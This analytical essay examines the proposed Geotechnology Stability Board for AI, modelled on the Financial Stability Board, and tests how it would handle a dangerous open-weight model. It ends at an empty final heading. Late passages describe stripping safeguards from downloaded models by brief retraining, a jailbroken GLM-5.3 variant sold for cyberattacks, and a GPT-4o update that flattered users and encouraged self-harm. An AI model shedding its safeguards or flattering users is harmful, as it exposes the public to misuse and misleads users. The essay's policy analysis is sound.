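# The Geotechnology Stability Board: Bremmer and Suleyman's proposal for managing AI risk on the model of financial regulation

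## The 2023 essay and its three proposed regimes

The Geotechnology Stability Board is an international body that the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed in August 2023. It would work to maintain geopolitical stability while AI changes the world quickly. They modeled it on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which national authorities watch for dangers to the whole financial system. The proposal first appeared in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), an essay in the American journal Foreign Affairs, as one of three international "regimes" for AI. It takes up only a few paragraphs. Most of the essay explains why AI needs new institutions, and the case for the board depends on that explanation.

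Bremmer was then president of Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy he had founded, and of its sister company GZERO Media. Suleyman had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and was running a newer company, Inflection AI. In an interview on publication day, PBS's *Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman on the Race to Regulate AI* (2023), Bremmer said that this was the only piece he had felt unable to write alone, because he was not a technologist. Suleyman also had a stake in the outcome. The essay discloses that Inflection was one of seven developers that had made voluntary safety pledges that July, and it recommends giving such companies a formal role in making the rules.

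### Why governments would fail alone

Bremmer and Suleyman start from the technology. By their figures, the computation used to train the most powerful models had grown tenfold a year for ten years. The most advanced abilities also soon become cheap. Within three years of the release of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, open-source teams had matched it with models less than a sixtieth of its size that anyone could download for free. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing, even for someone who steals or leaks it. Meta's Llama-1 was on the open internet within days of its debut. Almost all AI is also "dual use", meaning that the same system can serve civilian and military ends, as when software that diagnoses diseases might also help someone design one.

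Bremmer and Suleyman conclude that rules in some countries are of little use while others have none, because a single "breakout" model could do damage everywhere. They offer little argument for this. A dangerous model, once released, does more harm in some places than in others, depending on who has prepared for it, and their own plan for a crisis body assumes that people can contain some of the damage after a release.

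Politics makes the problem harder. Washington and Beijing both treat AI as a race that only one of them can win, and each fears the other's lead more than the technology itself, so both speed up. Both see a pause in development, which some industry leaders called for in 2023, as unilateral disarmament. Even if the two governments wanted to stop, Bremmer and Suleyman doubt that they could, because outside China a handful of companies decide what the models can do and who may use them. Those companies might keep their lead, or many small developers might overtake them, but either way the work goes on outside government. Rules agreed only among political leaders would leave out the people who control the technology.

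Bremmer and Suleyman call this predicament the "AI power paradox", but they do not always mean the same thing by it. In the essay, the paradox is that AI creates policy problems while its pace and spread make those problems progressively harder to solve, so each year of delay makes the next year's rules harder to write. On PBS, Bremmer explained that he had always thought of power in terms of governments, but the largest shift in power of his lifetime was now happening outside them. *Technoprudentialism* (2023), a companion brief from Eurasia Group, describes a technology too powerful to govern easily and too beneficial to ban by reflex. Governments need quicker institutions if the problem is speed, but even those would fail without the companies if the problem is who controls AI.

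### The technopolar order

The claim about who controls AI comes from Bremmer's 2021 idea of a "technopolar" order. In GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it's too late?* he defines this order as one in which technology companies effectively hold sovereignty over their digital domains at governments' expense. On this view, AI extends that sovereignty well beyond the internet.

Other scholars of international politics had already rejected the idea. Stephen Walt of Harvard observed that companies owe even their legal existence to rules that governments enact and enforce, in the article on which Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) is based. Daniel Drezner's *“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing* gave examples of states restricting technology companies. During Donald Trump's first term, Beijing had asserted control over TikTok to prevent its sale to an American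 firm. Washington had restricted semiconductor exports to China even though the rules hurt Apple and Intel.

In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* (2025), Bremmer conceded that states had regained economic and technological ground and that China had reined in its technology sector completely. In the United States he saw corporate and state power fusing, which he thought potentially even more dangerous than China's top-down surveillance state. He still held that no government could move fast enough to control AI development. Companies also have a financial advantage. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes OpenAI researchers who thought it plausible in February 2026 that private spending on advanced AI exceeded the military research budget of nearly every country.

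A large budget does not make a company sovereign, though. Drezner's examples show governments overruling these companies when they care enough, and Bremmer and Suleyman themselves make an exception for China. The criticism does not undermine the narrower point that developers know things about their models that regulators do not. That is a good reason to include developers in discussions, but a weaker reason to let them sign international agreements, as Bremmer and Suleyman want.

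### Five principles and a veto

Bremmer and Suleyman set out five principles for any system of AI governance, and Eurasia Group's *5 Principles for AI Governance* (2023) restates them with a reason for each.

- Precautionary: governments should prevent harms before they occur, and developers should bear the burden of proving that a system is reasonably safe.
- Agile: institutions must be able to correct their rules as quickly as the technology changes.
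- Inclusive: everyone whose cooperation regulation needs in practice should take part, technology companies above all, but also scientists, trade unions and civil society groups.
- Impermeable: the rules must cover every country and the whole supply chain, from chip factories to end users, with easy entry and costly exit.
- Targeted: each kind of risk needs its own tool, so regulators must keep a current catalogue of AI's possible effects and have direct access to key models.

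Some of these principles are in tension. A system that binds every country and company is slow to negotiate and amend, which makes it hard to keep agile. Bremmer and Suleyman do not say how they would trade one for the other. *Beyond the Paradox*, a response from One World Trust, a British charity that works on global governance, welcomes the principles but finds it unclear how governance with "no gaps" would come about. Unlike the essay, it suggests an overarching convention, similar to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, to set common objectives and link the separate institutions.

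According to the essay, inclusion means that companies should attend international summits and sign any agreements on AI, but they should not have the rights of states, and states should "always retain final veto power over policy decisions". Bremmer was less definite when speaking. On PBS he called for a hybrid of companies and governments but said he did not know whether this meant companies would sign treaties. A day later, in the short video talk *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer (2023) said that companies would be directly involved but would not get equal votes.

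The veto keeps elected governments, where they exist, above private firms, but it also brings back the problem the essay set out to solve. If each state holds a veto, the United States or China can block any rule that might slow it down, and Bremmer and Suleyman have just explained why both would want to. If states hold the veto only jointly, a single government could be bound against its will. The essay doesn't specify which arrangement it means. It warns against regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to its own interests, but offers no safeguard beyond telling governments to guard against it. One World Trust shares this concern and notes that making developers prove safety could itself raise barriers to entry that favour the largest firms.

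### Facts, restraint and crisis management

On top of the principles the authors would build at least three regimes, with models from climate policy, arms control and finance.

A scientific panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) would supply the facts. The IPCC is the UN body whose regular assessments give climate negotiators a shared account of the science. The AI panel would evaluate the state of the technology, assess its risks impartially, forecast scenarios and consider technical policy solutions. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) calls it the Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence and proposes that the United Nations convene it. (The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025.) Suleyman wanted a stronger panel. On PBS he described one that could enter all the largest commercial and academic laboratories,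 probe and audit their models, and share the weaknesses it found with competitors so that they could be fixed. Such a panel would be closer to an inspectorate than to the IPCC, which only reviews existing research. The essay does ask for audits and direct access to models, but gives that work to regulators.

An arms-control regime between the United States and China would be responsible for restraint. The two countries would agree on guardrails that a third party could propose and police, with monitoring and verification of the physical inputs to AI, chiefly advanced chips and data centres. Eurasia Group's brief also includes the two countries' largest technology companies as founding participants. Bremmer said on PBS that both governments share an interest in preserving their own authority and keeping powerful AI away from people who would undermine it. He expected them to act on this only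 after "a few slaps in the face", meaning crises. In *Ian Bremmer*, a GZERO Media clip about the 2026 Munich Security Conference, he still saw "literally zero trust" between them on AI.

Bremmer and Suleyman borrow methods from nuclear arms control, even though a few pages earlier they dismiss it as an outdated comparison because AI is far easier to copy than a warhead and private companies control it. The two positions are consistent only because the monitoring applies to hardware. Data centres are large and chips are hard to make, so inspectors can count them. But Bremmer and Suleyman also concede that controls on chips do little to stop a trained model from spreading, since running a model takes far less hardware than training one. Chip monitoring could therefore slow the arrival of new dangerous models, but it could not recall one that had already spread.

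The Geotechnology Stability Board is meant to fill that gap. Eurasia Group's brief justifies it by the "near certainty" that AI will spread, bringing the risk that rogue or non-state actors will weaponize it. The board would be a technocratic body, supported by national regulators and international standard-setters, that pools expertise to prevent AI-related crises or respond before they spread. It would deal directly with the largest technology companies, which Bremmer and Suleyman liken to systemically important banks, whose failure could bring down others. They call the wider approach "technoprudentialism", which means limiting AI's risks to global stability without stifling innovation.

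One World Trust thought all three regimes worth serious consideration but had doubts about each. It said the panel would have to report far more often than the IPCC does. It called the plan for managing great-power tensions "somewhat nebulous" and said it needed more participants, including Russia. It also thought a board that only responded to events might prove inadequate as AI advanced, and suggested exploring a world federal government, a far more ambitious idea than anything in the essay.

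### Existing efforts and the IMF article

Marc Rotenberg, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy in Washington, answered the essay in a letter titled "An AI Oversight" in the November/December 2023 issue of Foreign Affairs. The essay omits work that was already under way at the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies), the G20, UNESCO and the Council of Europe.

The essay mentions the G7's Hiroshima process, the EU's AI Act, Britain's voluntary approach and a call by the UN secretary-general for a watchdog, but not the OECD, the G20, UNESCO or the Council of Europe. The OECD adopted principles for AI in 2019, and the G20, which includes both the United States and China, endorsed principles drawn from them the same year. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and the Council of Europe was drafting an AI treaty when the essay was published.

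Bremmer and Suleyman would defend omitting earlier efforts on the grounds that these are too slow or not global. They say this of the EU, whose AI Act would not apply in full before 2026, and of Britain, and they are right about both. The Geneva Observer's *What Global AI Governance Must Do* similarly argues that no effort by the G7, the EU or the United States is universal and that the global South has had little voice. But the objection fails for UNESCO, whose membership is nearly worldwide. A better defence is that the OECD, G20 and UNESCO texts are soft law, which states may ignore without legal penalty, and that the Council of Europe's treaty was unfinished. The essay does call for legally binding rules. Yet the FSB, its chosen model, also sets standards that are not legally binding, so Bremmer and Suleyman can hardly dismiss the older texts on that ground alone. The omission most weakens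 their call for "starting from scratch", because governments had already agreed on a good deal.

By December, Bremmer and Suleyman had stopped pressing the institutional plan, at least in print. *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), their article of about three pages in the International Monetary Fund's magazine F&D, omits both the three regimes and the Geotechnology Stability Board, although the August essay had held up the IMF as one of its models. The article repeats the power paradox and all five principles, and it still calls for companies to be parties to international agreements, but it leaves out the state veto. It is also more pessimistic about verification, which it says would be even harder for AI than it had been for nuclear weapons thirty years earlier.

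Bremmer and Suleyman give no reason for the change. It may be due to lack of space or to events, since they note that the UN had by then launched an advisory body on AI and that the president of the European Commission had called for a panel like the IPCC. They now say that countries must agree on a way of thinking about AI before they can build institutions for it, and they offer the principles "as a start". They do not withdraw their proposal for the board. Bremmer also still supports international oversight. In GZERO Media's *Why AI needs a global referee* (2026), he argues that it must eventually reach beyond Washington and its allies, because start-ups already widely use cheap Chinese models that no American rule can govern.

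## How the Financial Stability Board works and what "technoprudential" borrows from it

Bremmer and Suleyman describe the institution they want to copy in a single sentence, so the strength of the comparison depends on details they leave out. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) practises macroprudential policy, which is regulation aimed at the safety of the financial system as a whole. Ordinary supervision checks whether each bank is sound by itself, but the system can collapse even if every bank passes that test.

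Suppose ten banks each own $100 of assets, half of it in the same kind of mortgage bond, and each owes $92. Each has $8 of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, and could survive a 15 percent fall in the bond's price, so an examiner who visits any one of them finds nothing wrong. If the bond then falls by 6 percent, each bank loses $3, which leaves $5 of capital against $97 of assets, or about 5 percent. To get back to 8 percent, each must shrink to roughly $62 of assets, so it tries to sell about $35 of its remaining $47 of bonds and pay off debt. One bank could do this without moving the market, but when all ten try, buyers are scarce. If the price drops by another 11 percent, all ten have lost their capital. The danger came from the banks holding the same kind of bond, which an examiner could not see from any single bank's accounts. A macroprudential regulator looks for such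 overlaps and may make banks build up extra capital in good times.

### A club of regulators

The G20 created the FSB in April 2009, after the failure of a few large firms spread panic worldwide. It replaced the Financial Stability Forum, a looser group that the G7 had set up in 1999 without large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil. The G20 brought those countries in, gave the new body a broader mandate and had its members commit to peer reviews.

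The FSB is small, with authorities from 25 jurisdictions, ten international organisations and standard-setting bodies, and 40 secretariat staff in Basel, according to an FSB financial report (2025). It can be small because its members are finance ministries, central banks and supervisors, which already have legal powers and inspectors at home. It operates under a charter rather than a treaty, and under that charter its decisions are not binding. Members decide by consensus. Their plenary meets in person only twice a year, according to the FSB's *Multilateralism, Utopia, and the Financial Stability Board* (2026), a speech by its secretary general, John Schindler.

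### One risk, from warning to peer review

Money market funds illustrate the method. These funds pool investors' cash and lend it for short periods to governments, banks and companies. Investors expect to withdraw at any time, but a fund cannot always sell its holdings that fast, so it is vulnerable to runs like the one on American funds in 2008. The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) describes how regulators responded.

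In 2011 the G20's leaders agreed to develop policies for lending outside the banking system, and the FSB began monitoring that sector every year. IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, wrote the standard for money market funds in 2012. It covered how funds value their assets, how much they hold in assets they can sell quickly, and what they must do if they promise investors a fixed share price. Each country then had to write the standard into its own rules. By September 2024 every FSB member had adopted the valuation approach, and all but five had the liquidity rules in force. IOSCO also checked the content of national rules, and in 2020 it found that nine jurisdictions, with about 95 percent of the world's money fund assets, were generally in line with the standard.

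In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors again rushed to withdraw their money, and public authorities had to intervene. Most of the big markets had implemented the agreed standard, but it had flaws. For example, some rules set thresholds that gave investors a reason to leave before a fund reached them. The FSB issued new proposals in 2021, and by early 2024 seven jurisdictions had introduced or adjusted tools of their own. It scheduled a review for 2026 of whether the proposals work.

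The FSB did learn from its mistake, which counts in favour of the model, but it took eight years and a crisis to expose the flaw and several more years to start fixing it. Bank reform has been slower still. The same review projects that nearly 20 years will pass between the start of Basel III, the main package of bank rules written after 2008, and its full adoption, and calls this "a lack of agility in the system". An AI board that worked at this speed would fail to meet the essay's own principle of agility, one of its five, and would be writing rules for models that had long been out of use.

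### How far members keep their promises

The FSB cannot compel anyone, so it relies on publicity, peer pressure and the expectation that members will do what they agreed to. Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair who led a review at the G20's request, reported a "concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation".

Implementation varies widely. Reforms to derivatives trading are largely complete, and the countries that lag have small markets. Delays to the final part of Basel III, due in January 2023, are more serious because they involve more important markets. As of October 2025, Britain planned to finish in 2027, while the United States had proposed rules in 2023, met public opposition and set no new date. Compliance is worst for a plan to pool data on short-term loans backed by securities, a market where hidden borrowing can build up. One jurisdiction complied fully, 14 complied in part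 and nine did not comply.

FSB members have generally made the most progress on reforms they agreed soon after the 2008 crisis. Quarles and colleagues suggest that memories of the crisis may have motivated them, and note that Switzerland began far-reaching reforms only after Credit Suisse, one of its two largest banks, failed in 2023. This resembles the pattern Bremmer expects in AI, where he thinks Washington and Beijing will cooperate only after crises. Work on cheaper international payments also depends on national governments. Schindler counted 29 jurisdictions that had agreed to write voluntary action plans, and the FSB's *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary* (2026), published in November, again tied progress to action by national authorities and companies.

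### How a bank gets the label

The essay likens the largest technology companies to "systemically important" banks, a formal status with a published test. The Basel Committee, which writes international bank standards, designed a score with 13 indicators in five equally weighted categories: size, interconnectedness, substitutability (how hard it would be to replace the bank's services), complexity and cross-border activity. For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's figure by the total for a sample of large banks and multiply by 10,000. A bank with 4 percent of the sample's total exposures gets 400 points for size, which adds 80 points to its final score because size is a fifth of the whole. A bank that scores at least 130 joins the list of global systemically important banks, and roughly every further 100 points moves it up a "bucket". Supervisors can also use their judgement to add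 a bank.

The FSB's 2026 list has 29 banks, according to *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service Yicai (第一财经). JPMorgan Chase is alone in the fourth of the list's five buckets, and the fifth is empty. Banks in the lowest bucket need extra capital worth 1 percent of their risk-weighted assets, and the requirement rises with each bucket. When the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China moved from the second bucket to the third in 2025, its surcharge rose from 1.5 to 2 percent. Banks on the list must also issue a minimum amount of debt that authorities can write off or turn into shares if the bank fails, so that investors take losses before taxpayers do. Each bank prepares a plan for its own orderly closure, and regulators from the countries where it operates meet in a standing crisis group. National authorities impose all these duties, since the FSB's list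 has no legal force of its own.

Credit Suisse was on the list. When it failed, the Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, with public money as a backstop, rather than carry out the closure plan they had prepared. The FSB concluded that its framework was still credible and that the planning had helped, which is a generous reading given that the authorities avoided using the plan.

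Regulators have also struggled to apply the label "systemically important" beyond banks. They published a list of insurers in 2013, suspended it in 2020 and dropped it in 2022. Regulation Asia's *Financial Stability Board* news page reports that new guidance in April 2026 replaced those designations with six criteria for deciding which insurers must plan for failure. The FSB lists clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, but a 2015 proposal to cover other financial firms was never adopted. If financial regulators cannot agree on which fund managers are systemically important, it will not be easy to agree on which AI companies are.

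### The same score for an AI company

Bremmer and Suleyman do not say how to decide which technology companies are systemically important, but the categories used for banks are an obvious place to start.

| Category | What it measures in a bank | Nearest equivalent in a large AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, in money | Users, revenue or computing power, which could each give a different ranking |
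| Interconnectedness | Debts to and claims on other financial firms | Hospitals, banks and public agencies that run on its models |
| Substitutability | Share of payments, custody, underwriting and trading | How quickly customers could switch to another model |
| Complexity | Derivatives and assets that are hard to value | None that measures the same problem |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts abroad | Foreign users of its online services, but not of copies they have downloaded |

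Interconnectedness and substitutability carry over best to AI. If thousands of organisations depend on one company's model and cannot easily replace it, an outage or a hidden flaw will hurt many of them at once, and a regulator could in principle count those organisations. Cross-border activity also carries over for a model that people use through the company's servers. Complexity doesn't carry over, because the problem with a complicated bank is that nobody can take it apart quickly when it fails, while the problem with an AI model is that even its developers cannot fully predict what it will do.

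The larger gap is that none of the categories measures how much harm a model could help someone do. A start-up with 20 employees that released an open-weight model able to guide someone in making a pathogen would score close to zero. The FSB defines a systemically important institution by the damage its "distress or disorderly failure" would cause, but an AI company can endanger others while it is profitable and its product works as designed. The bank score is also relative, so if every company's models became twice as dangerous in a year, no company's score would change.

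The duties that come with the label would also need to change. Extra capital could help an AI company compensate victims, but it would not undo the leak of a model. Closure planning is more useful. For example, regulators could require a company whose model runs in hospitals to arrange for someone else to keep it running if the company went bankrupt.

### What technoprudentialism takes from finance

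The essay defines technoprudentialism by its goal of limiting AI's risks to global stability without stifling innovation. Eurasia Group's brief extends the term to emerging technologies in general, calls the risks "systemic" and adds that the aim is to deal with them before they occur. Both texts compare this to the work of the FSB, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The three differ more than the comparison implies, because the FSB, unlike the IMF, has no treaty and no money to lend to governments in trouble.

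Technoprudentialism borrows the goal of macroprudential policy, stability without lost growth, but little of its reasoning. The ten banks in the example were each sound and failed because of what they shared. *The AI power paradox* is mostly about the opposite case, where a single badly governed country, company or model does the damage. This weakest-link problem is closer to keeping nuclear material away from thieves than to macroprudential regulation. AI also poses macroprudential risks in the strict sense. For example, a thousand companies might each test the same model, find it safe and then all hit the same flaw on the same day. The essay mentions "contagion" but gives no such example, although this is where the FSB would be most useful as a guide.

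### Is financial governance above politics?

Eurasia Group claims in its brief that macroprudential governance operates "largely above normal politics and geopolitics" because everyone recognises that financial stability is too important a public good to be subject to them. It claims that technoprudential governance would work the same way. Bremmer similarly argued in a GZERO Media explainer that the United States, China and Europe work together in macroprudential institutions despite their conflicts because global finance is too important to break.

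Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) reports that five large state-owned Chinese banks are on the FSB's latest list. Beijing takes part in the system that sets their surcharges. Schindler said in July 2026 that the FSB was as busy as it had ever been. Later that year, the FSB finished a set of 12 sound practices for financial firms that use AI.

But Schindler also said that the FSB had experienced "a change in consensus", perhaps larger or faster than in the past, and that members' finance ministries link its work to their governments' priorities. Climate may be an example. The G20 welcomed an FSB plan on climate-related financial risk in 2021, but the subject is missing from the priorities Schindler listed in 2026. In a foreword published by the FSB (2026) that March, its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote that "Multilateralism is being tested."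 Russia remains a member, but its authorities have agreed to stay away from meetings for now. Karen Petrou, in *Why the World Needs a Financial Stability Board That Isn’t This*, described two Republicans who were competing in late 2024 to chair the US House committee on finance, each promising to tear down the FSB's work. Petrou doubted that global finance would collapse if they succeeded.

The brief's claim is therefore too strong. Governments have kept cooperating on finance through a bad period for international institutions, but politics determines what they agree to do and whether they do it.

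Schindler's explanation for why financial regulators cooperate is more useful than the brief's, and less encouraging for AI. He argued that financial markets move risk to wherever the rules are weakest, and that in an open economy this risk can come back across the border, so common rules protect the countries that adopt them. He allowed that a country with a completely closed financial system might see no need for such rules. The United States and China each fear losing the lead in AI, and they have the same kind of shared interest as financial regulators only if a danger threatens them both, such as a terrorist with a capable model.

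### Strengths and limits of the analogy

The comparison with finance is strongest on how harm spreads. Banks and AI companies both serve customers in many countries, and a few large firms matter far more than the rest in both industries, so a regulator can achieve much by overseeing those few. Harm also crosses borders similarly. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of studies on what AI can learn from older institutions, gives the example of someone in one country misusing an AI system built in another to attack a third. Microsoft treats managing new risks to global stability, as the FSB does, as one of several functions that AI governance needs. It considers focusing on functions more useful than looking for the single best institution to copy.

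The first problem with the comparison is measurement. Bank regulators have an agreed definition of a capital ratio, which roughly measures how large a loss a bank can take, so they can compare it across countries and write a minimum into law. AI has no equivalent measure. Tests of ability show what a model can do under test conditions, and the computing power used in training is only a rough guide to danger. Small models also soon match large ones, as they did with GPT-3, so any fixed limit on scale would before long miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover. Without an agreed measure, peer reviewers could check little beyond whether a government had passed a law.

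Finance also has central banks, which can stop a panic. When a sound bank runs short of cash, its central bank can create money and lend it to the bank within hours. The FSB's standards did not prevent the run on money market funds in 2020, and central banks contained it. Nobody has an equivalent tool for a dangerous model that is already on thousands of computers. An AI board would therefore have to rely much more on prevention, which the FSB does slowly and its members do unevenly.

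The FSB could also build on national supervisors who had been inspecting banks for decades. A technocratic board of 40 people works when its members can send thousands of inspectors into firms. The EU has an AI Office with legal powers over the developers of the largest AI models, but few other governments have anything similar. Until governments have AI inspectors, a new board would have to build up its own staff or depend on what companies chose to tell it.

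The analogy with finance is weakest for deliberate misuse. Financial crises usually result from bad bets and fear, and most of the people who cause them would prefer the system to survive. Bremmer and Suleyman's board would face criminals, terrorists and hostile states that want to do damage. In finance, a different body handles such threats. The Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as riskier, which gives even non-members a reason to comply. The task force may be a better model than the FSB for dealing with AI misuse, although it also works through national authorities. Neither body has the kind of power the essay proposes for the new board, which could take down a dangerous model or direct governments to do so.

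## What the board would do and what powers it would need

Only one account of the board, the essay *The AI power paradox*, gives it the power to remove models. The board would have "clear authority" to take an extremely dangerous model offline or to order governments to do so, and Bremmer and Suleyman accept that this means some online censorship. Eurasia Group's brief from the same month describes a milder body that would assess weaknesses and coordinate what others do about them. The essay describes the job of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in almost the same words, so the brief's board is close to an FSB for AI. The essay's own proposal goes well beyond the FSB's role.

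| Function | The essay | Eurasia Group's brief |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing vulnerabilities | Implied, since the board pools expertise and resources | Stated as a main task |
| Crises | Prevent them or respond to them | React when disruptions occur |
| Contagion | Reduce the risk | No mention |
| Large companies | Deal with them directly, through a single line | Work closely with them |
| Regulatory arbitrage | Stop companies from hiding behind a legal home | No mention |
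| Open-weight models | Govern them, with a power of removal | No mention |

The brief covers all three regimes on one page, so some of these gaps may only reflect a lack of space. But removal is the proposal's most drastic power, and Bremmer also left it out of his GZERO Media column and his video talk on the essay. Bremmer and Suleyman do not explain the difference.

### What the two texts leave open

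In both texts the board would pool expertise, but neither says which countries would join, who would pay or how members would vote. Membership matters because few governments have AI inspectors of their own. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, points out that governments cannot coordinate responses to threats they cannot see. It suggests building cross-border response teams on the network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, and starting among allies. Such teams could begin work fairly soon, but a group of Western allies would leave out China, whose developers release many of the leading open-weight models.

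Bremmer and Suleyman don't define a crisis. The dangers they list elsewhere in the essay range from misinformation and lost jobs to engineered pandemics, and it is hard to imagine one emergency body handling all of them. Chatham House recommends that governments set trigger conditions in advance and keep the resulting emergency powers under court control. To prevent a crisis, the board would also have to see models before their release and be able to delay them, and the essay does not give it that power.

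The essay does not say how the board would limit contagion, and AI failures can spread in at least two ways that need different responses. A fault in a company's online service reaches all its customers at once, but the company can also fix it for everyone at the same time. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). By contrast, a downloaded model spreads through copying, and its developer cannot withdraw it.

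Direct contact with the largest companies would therefore help most with services those companies run themselves. The essay does not specify whether a company would have to answer the board's questions or obey its requests. It is also unclear whether companies would belong to the board. In the essay, the board deals with them as outsiders, but in his video talk Bremmer described a group of "both national and technology actors" that would respond together. A member company might be able to delay measures against its own products.

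Bremmer and Suleyman rely on the board's "authority rooted in government support" to deal with regulatory arbitrage. Even with that support, the board could do little about a developer that was banned in one country and moved its legal home to another that had not joined the board, unless members had agreed to keep that developer out of their markets. Neither text includes such an agreement.

The power to remove models is the least specified. Unlike the FSB, a body that gives orders to governments would need either a treaty or national laws that oblige officials to act on its findings. The UN Security Council can already bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can block a decision. Bremmer and Suleyman do not choose among these routes or say how dangerous a model must be, who would judge it, or whether its developer could appeal.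 *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos's review of 49 proposals, describes one by Gutierrez that combines international alerts about dangerous systems with an arbitration board where developers could contest the alerts.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose a start-up uploads an open-weight model to a large hosting site. Within a week, people in dozens of countries have downloaded it, and other sites carry copies and modified versions. A university laboratory then finds that the model can reliably help someone make a dangerous virus after a little extra training.

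Developers of open-weight models cannot monitor how people use them or trace misuse to its source, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Few developers report testing beforehand what a modified version could do. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had published such tests before release. A body modeled on the Financial Stability Board would learn of a dangerous model if a member government reported it. The board would need its own testers and a confidential way for researchers to report findings, since a public warning would also alert people who might misuse the model.

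Next, someone has to assess how much the release has added to the danger. In August 2025 OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), other leading open-weight models did about as well. If three similar models are already in circulation, removing a fourth achieves little. FSB members could discuss such a question for months, but the board would need a threshold that governments had agreed beforehand and specialists who could answer the question in a day or two.

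The decision might take longer than the scientific assessment, because under the FSB's consensus rule the start-up's home government could delay it. To act quickly, the board would need majority voting or an official who could order a temporary removal, subject to later review. Both are hard to reconcile with the final veto that Bremmer and Suleyman reserve for states. Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b at over 3 million a month. For a model that popular, a week of deliberation would allow about 700,000 more downloads, although many would be repeats by the same users.

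Governments might also be reluctant to use the power. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story from November, describes officials who were deeply concerned about the spread of powerful Chinese open-weight models. But they were considering only a requirement that American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, because new restrictions could anger industry or Beijing.

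If the board decides to act, it has to give an order that somebody will obey, but an FSB-type body could only publish a recommendation. The FSB's head has urged regulators to prioritize the safe release of advanced models, as PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* reports, but cannot require it. A national agency with the legal power to enforce the board's order would have to impose it on the hosting site. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer has lost control of a model, but only at the right chokepoints. The obvious chokepoint in this case is the hosting site.

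It is easy to remove a model from one site but hard to find every version of it. In October 2026 Hugging Face, a major platform for sharing models, took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose uploader had stripped out its safeguards and marketed it for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that the same uploader still offered another stripped version of GLM-5.3. In July the platform had hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored". The board's order would therefore have to cover modified versions as well as the original file. Researchers have developed methods that can infer from a model's parameters which model it was derived from, and these could help a platform find modified versions.

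Even a thorough search would leave copies on private computers and on sites in countries outside the board. Casper and colleagues know of no reliable way to stop people from using or sharing them. Uko (2026) reports in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make even a national ban nearly impossible to enforce. The largest models take expertise and costly hardware to run, so the board could still ask cloud companies to refuse to host this one. It could also warn firms that sell synthetic DNA to check orders more closely. An FSB-type body could pass on the same requests, so the removal power adds nothing at this stage.

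Bremmer and Suleyman suggest that Washington and Beijing could use "interventionist cybertools" against proliferation, the only tools in the essay that might reach private copies of AI models. They do not say what these would do, but deleting a file from a stranger's computer in another country is hacking, and that country would probably treat it as an attack.

Removing a model from the main platforms still has some value. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is a significant barrier to many casual misusers, though motivated ones can find copies elsewhere. In the hypothetical case, the order would keep the model from many people who had not yet looked for it, but not from a capable group that saved the file in the first week.

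### Safeguards inside the model

Bremmer and Suleyman also hope that the United States and China will build safety constraints into open models, for example to limit the information the models can provide about biological weapons. If such constraints worked, the board would rarely need to remove anything, but so far they have not worked well.

Someone who has downloaded a model can retrain it on a small set of examples until it stops refusing requests. Researchers measure a safeguard's strength partly by how many training steps, or small adjustments to the model's parameters, it withstands. Casper and colleagues report that dozens of steps are often enough to undo the usual safeguards. The best methods for hardening a finished model have withstood only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them, although their inventors often claim far more. In one set of the Anthropic tests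 that Stokel-Walker describes, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request after its restrictions were removed.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data. The filtering needed less than 1 percent of the computing power used in training, and the safeguard withstood thousands of steps of retraining. But the filter also removed many harmless documents, and the model could still answer dangerous questions when a user supplied a relevant textbook or paper. Retraining for thousands of steps may also take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though an attacker would have to find suitable training material. Another team found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss.

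Filtering training data is worth requiring where it works, because it makes misuse harder for people who lack the knowledge themselves. But developers have to do it before training, so a board that first examines a model after its release would be too late to require it.

### Objections and replies

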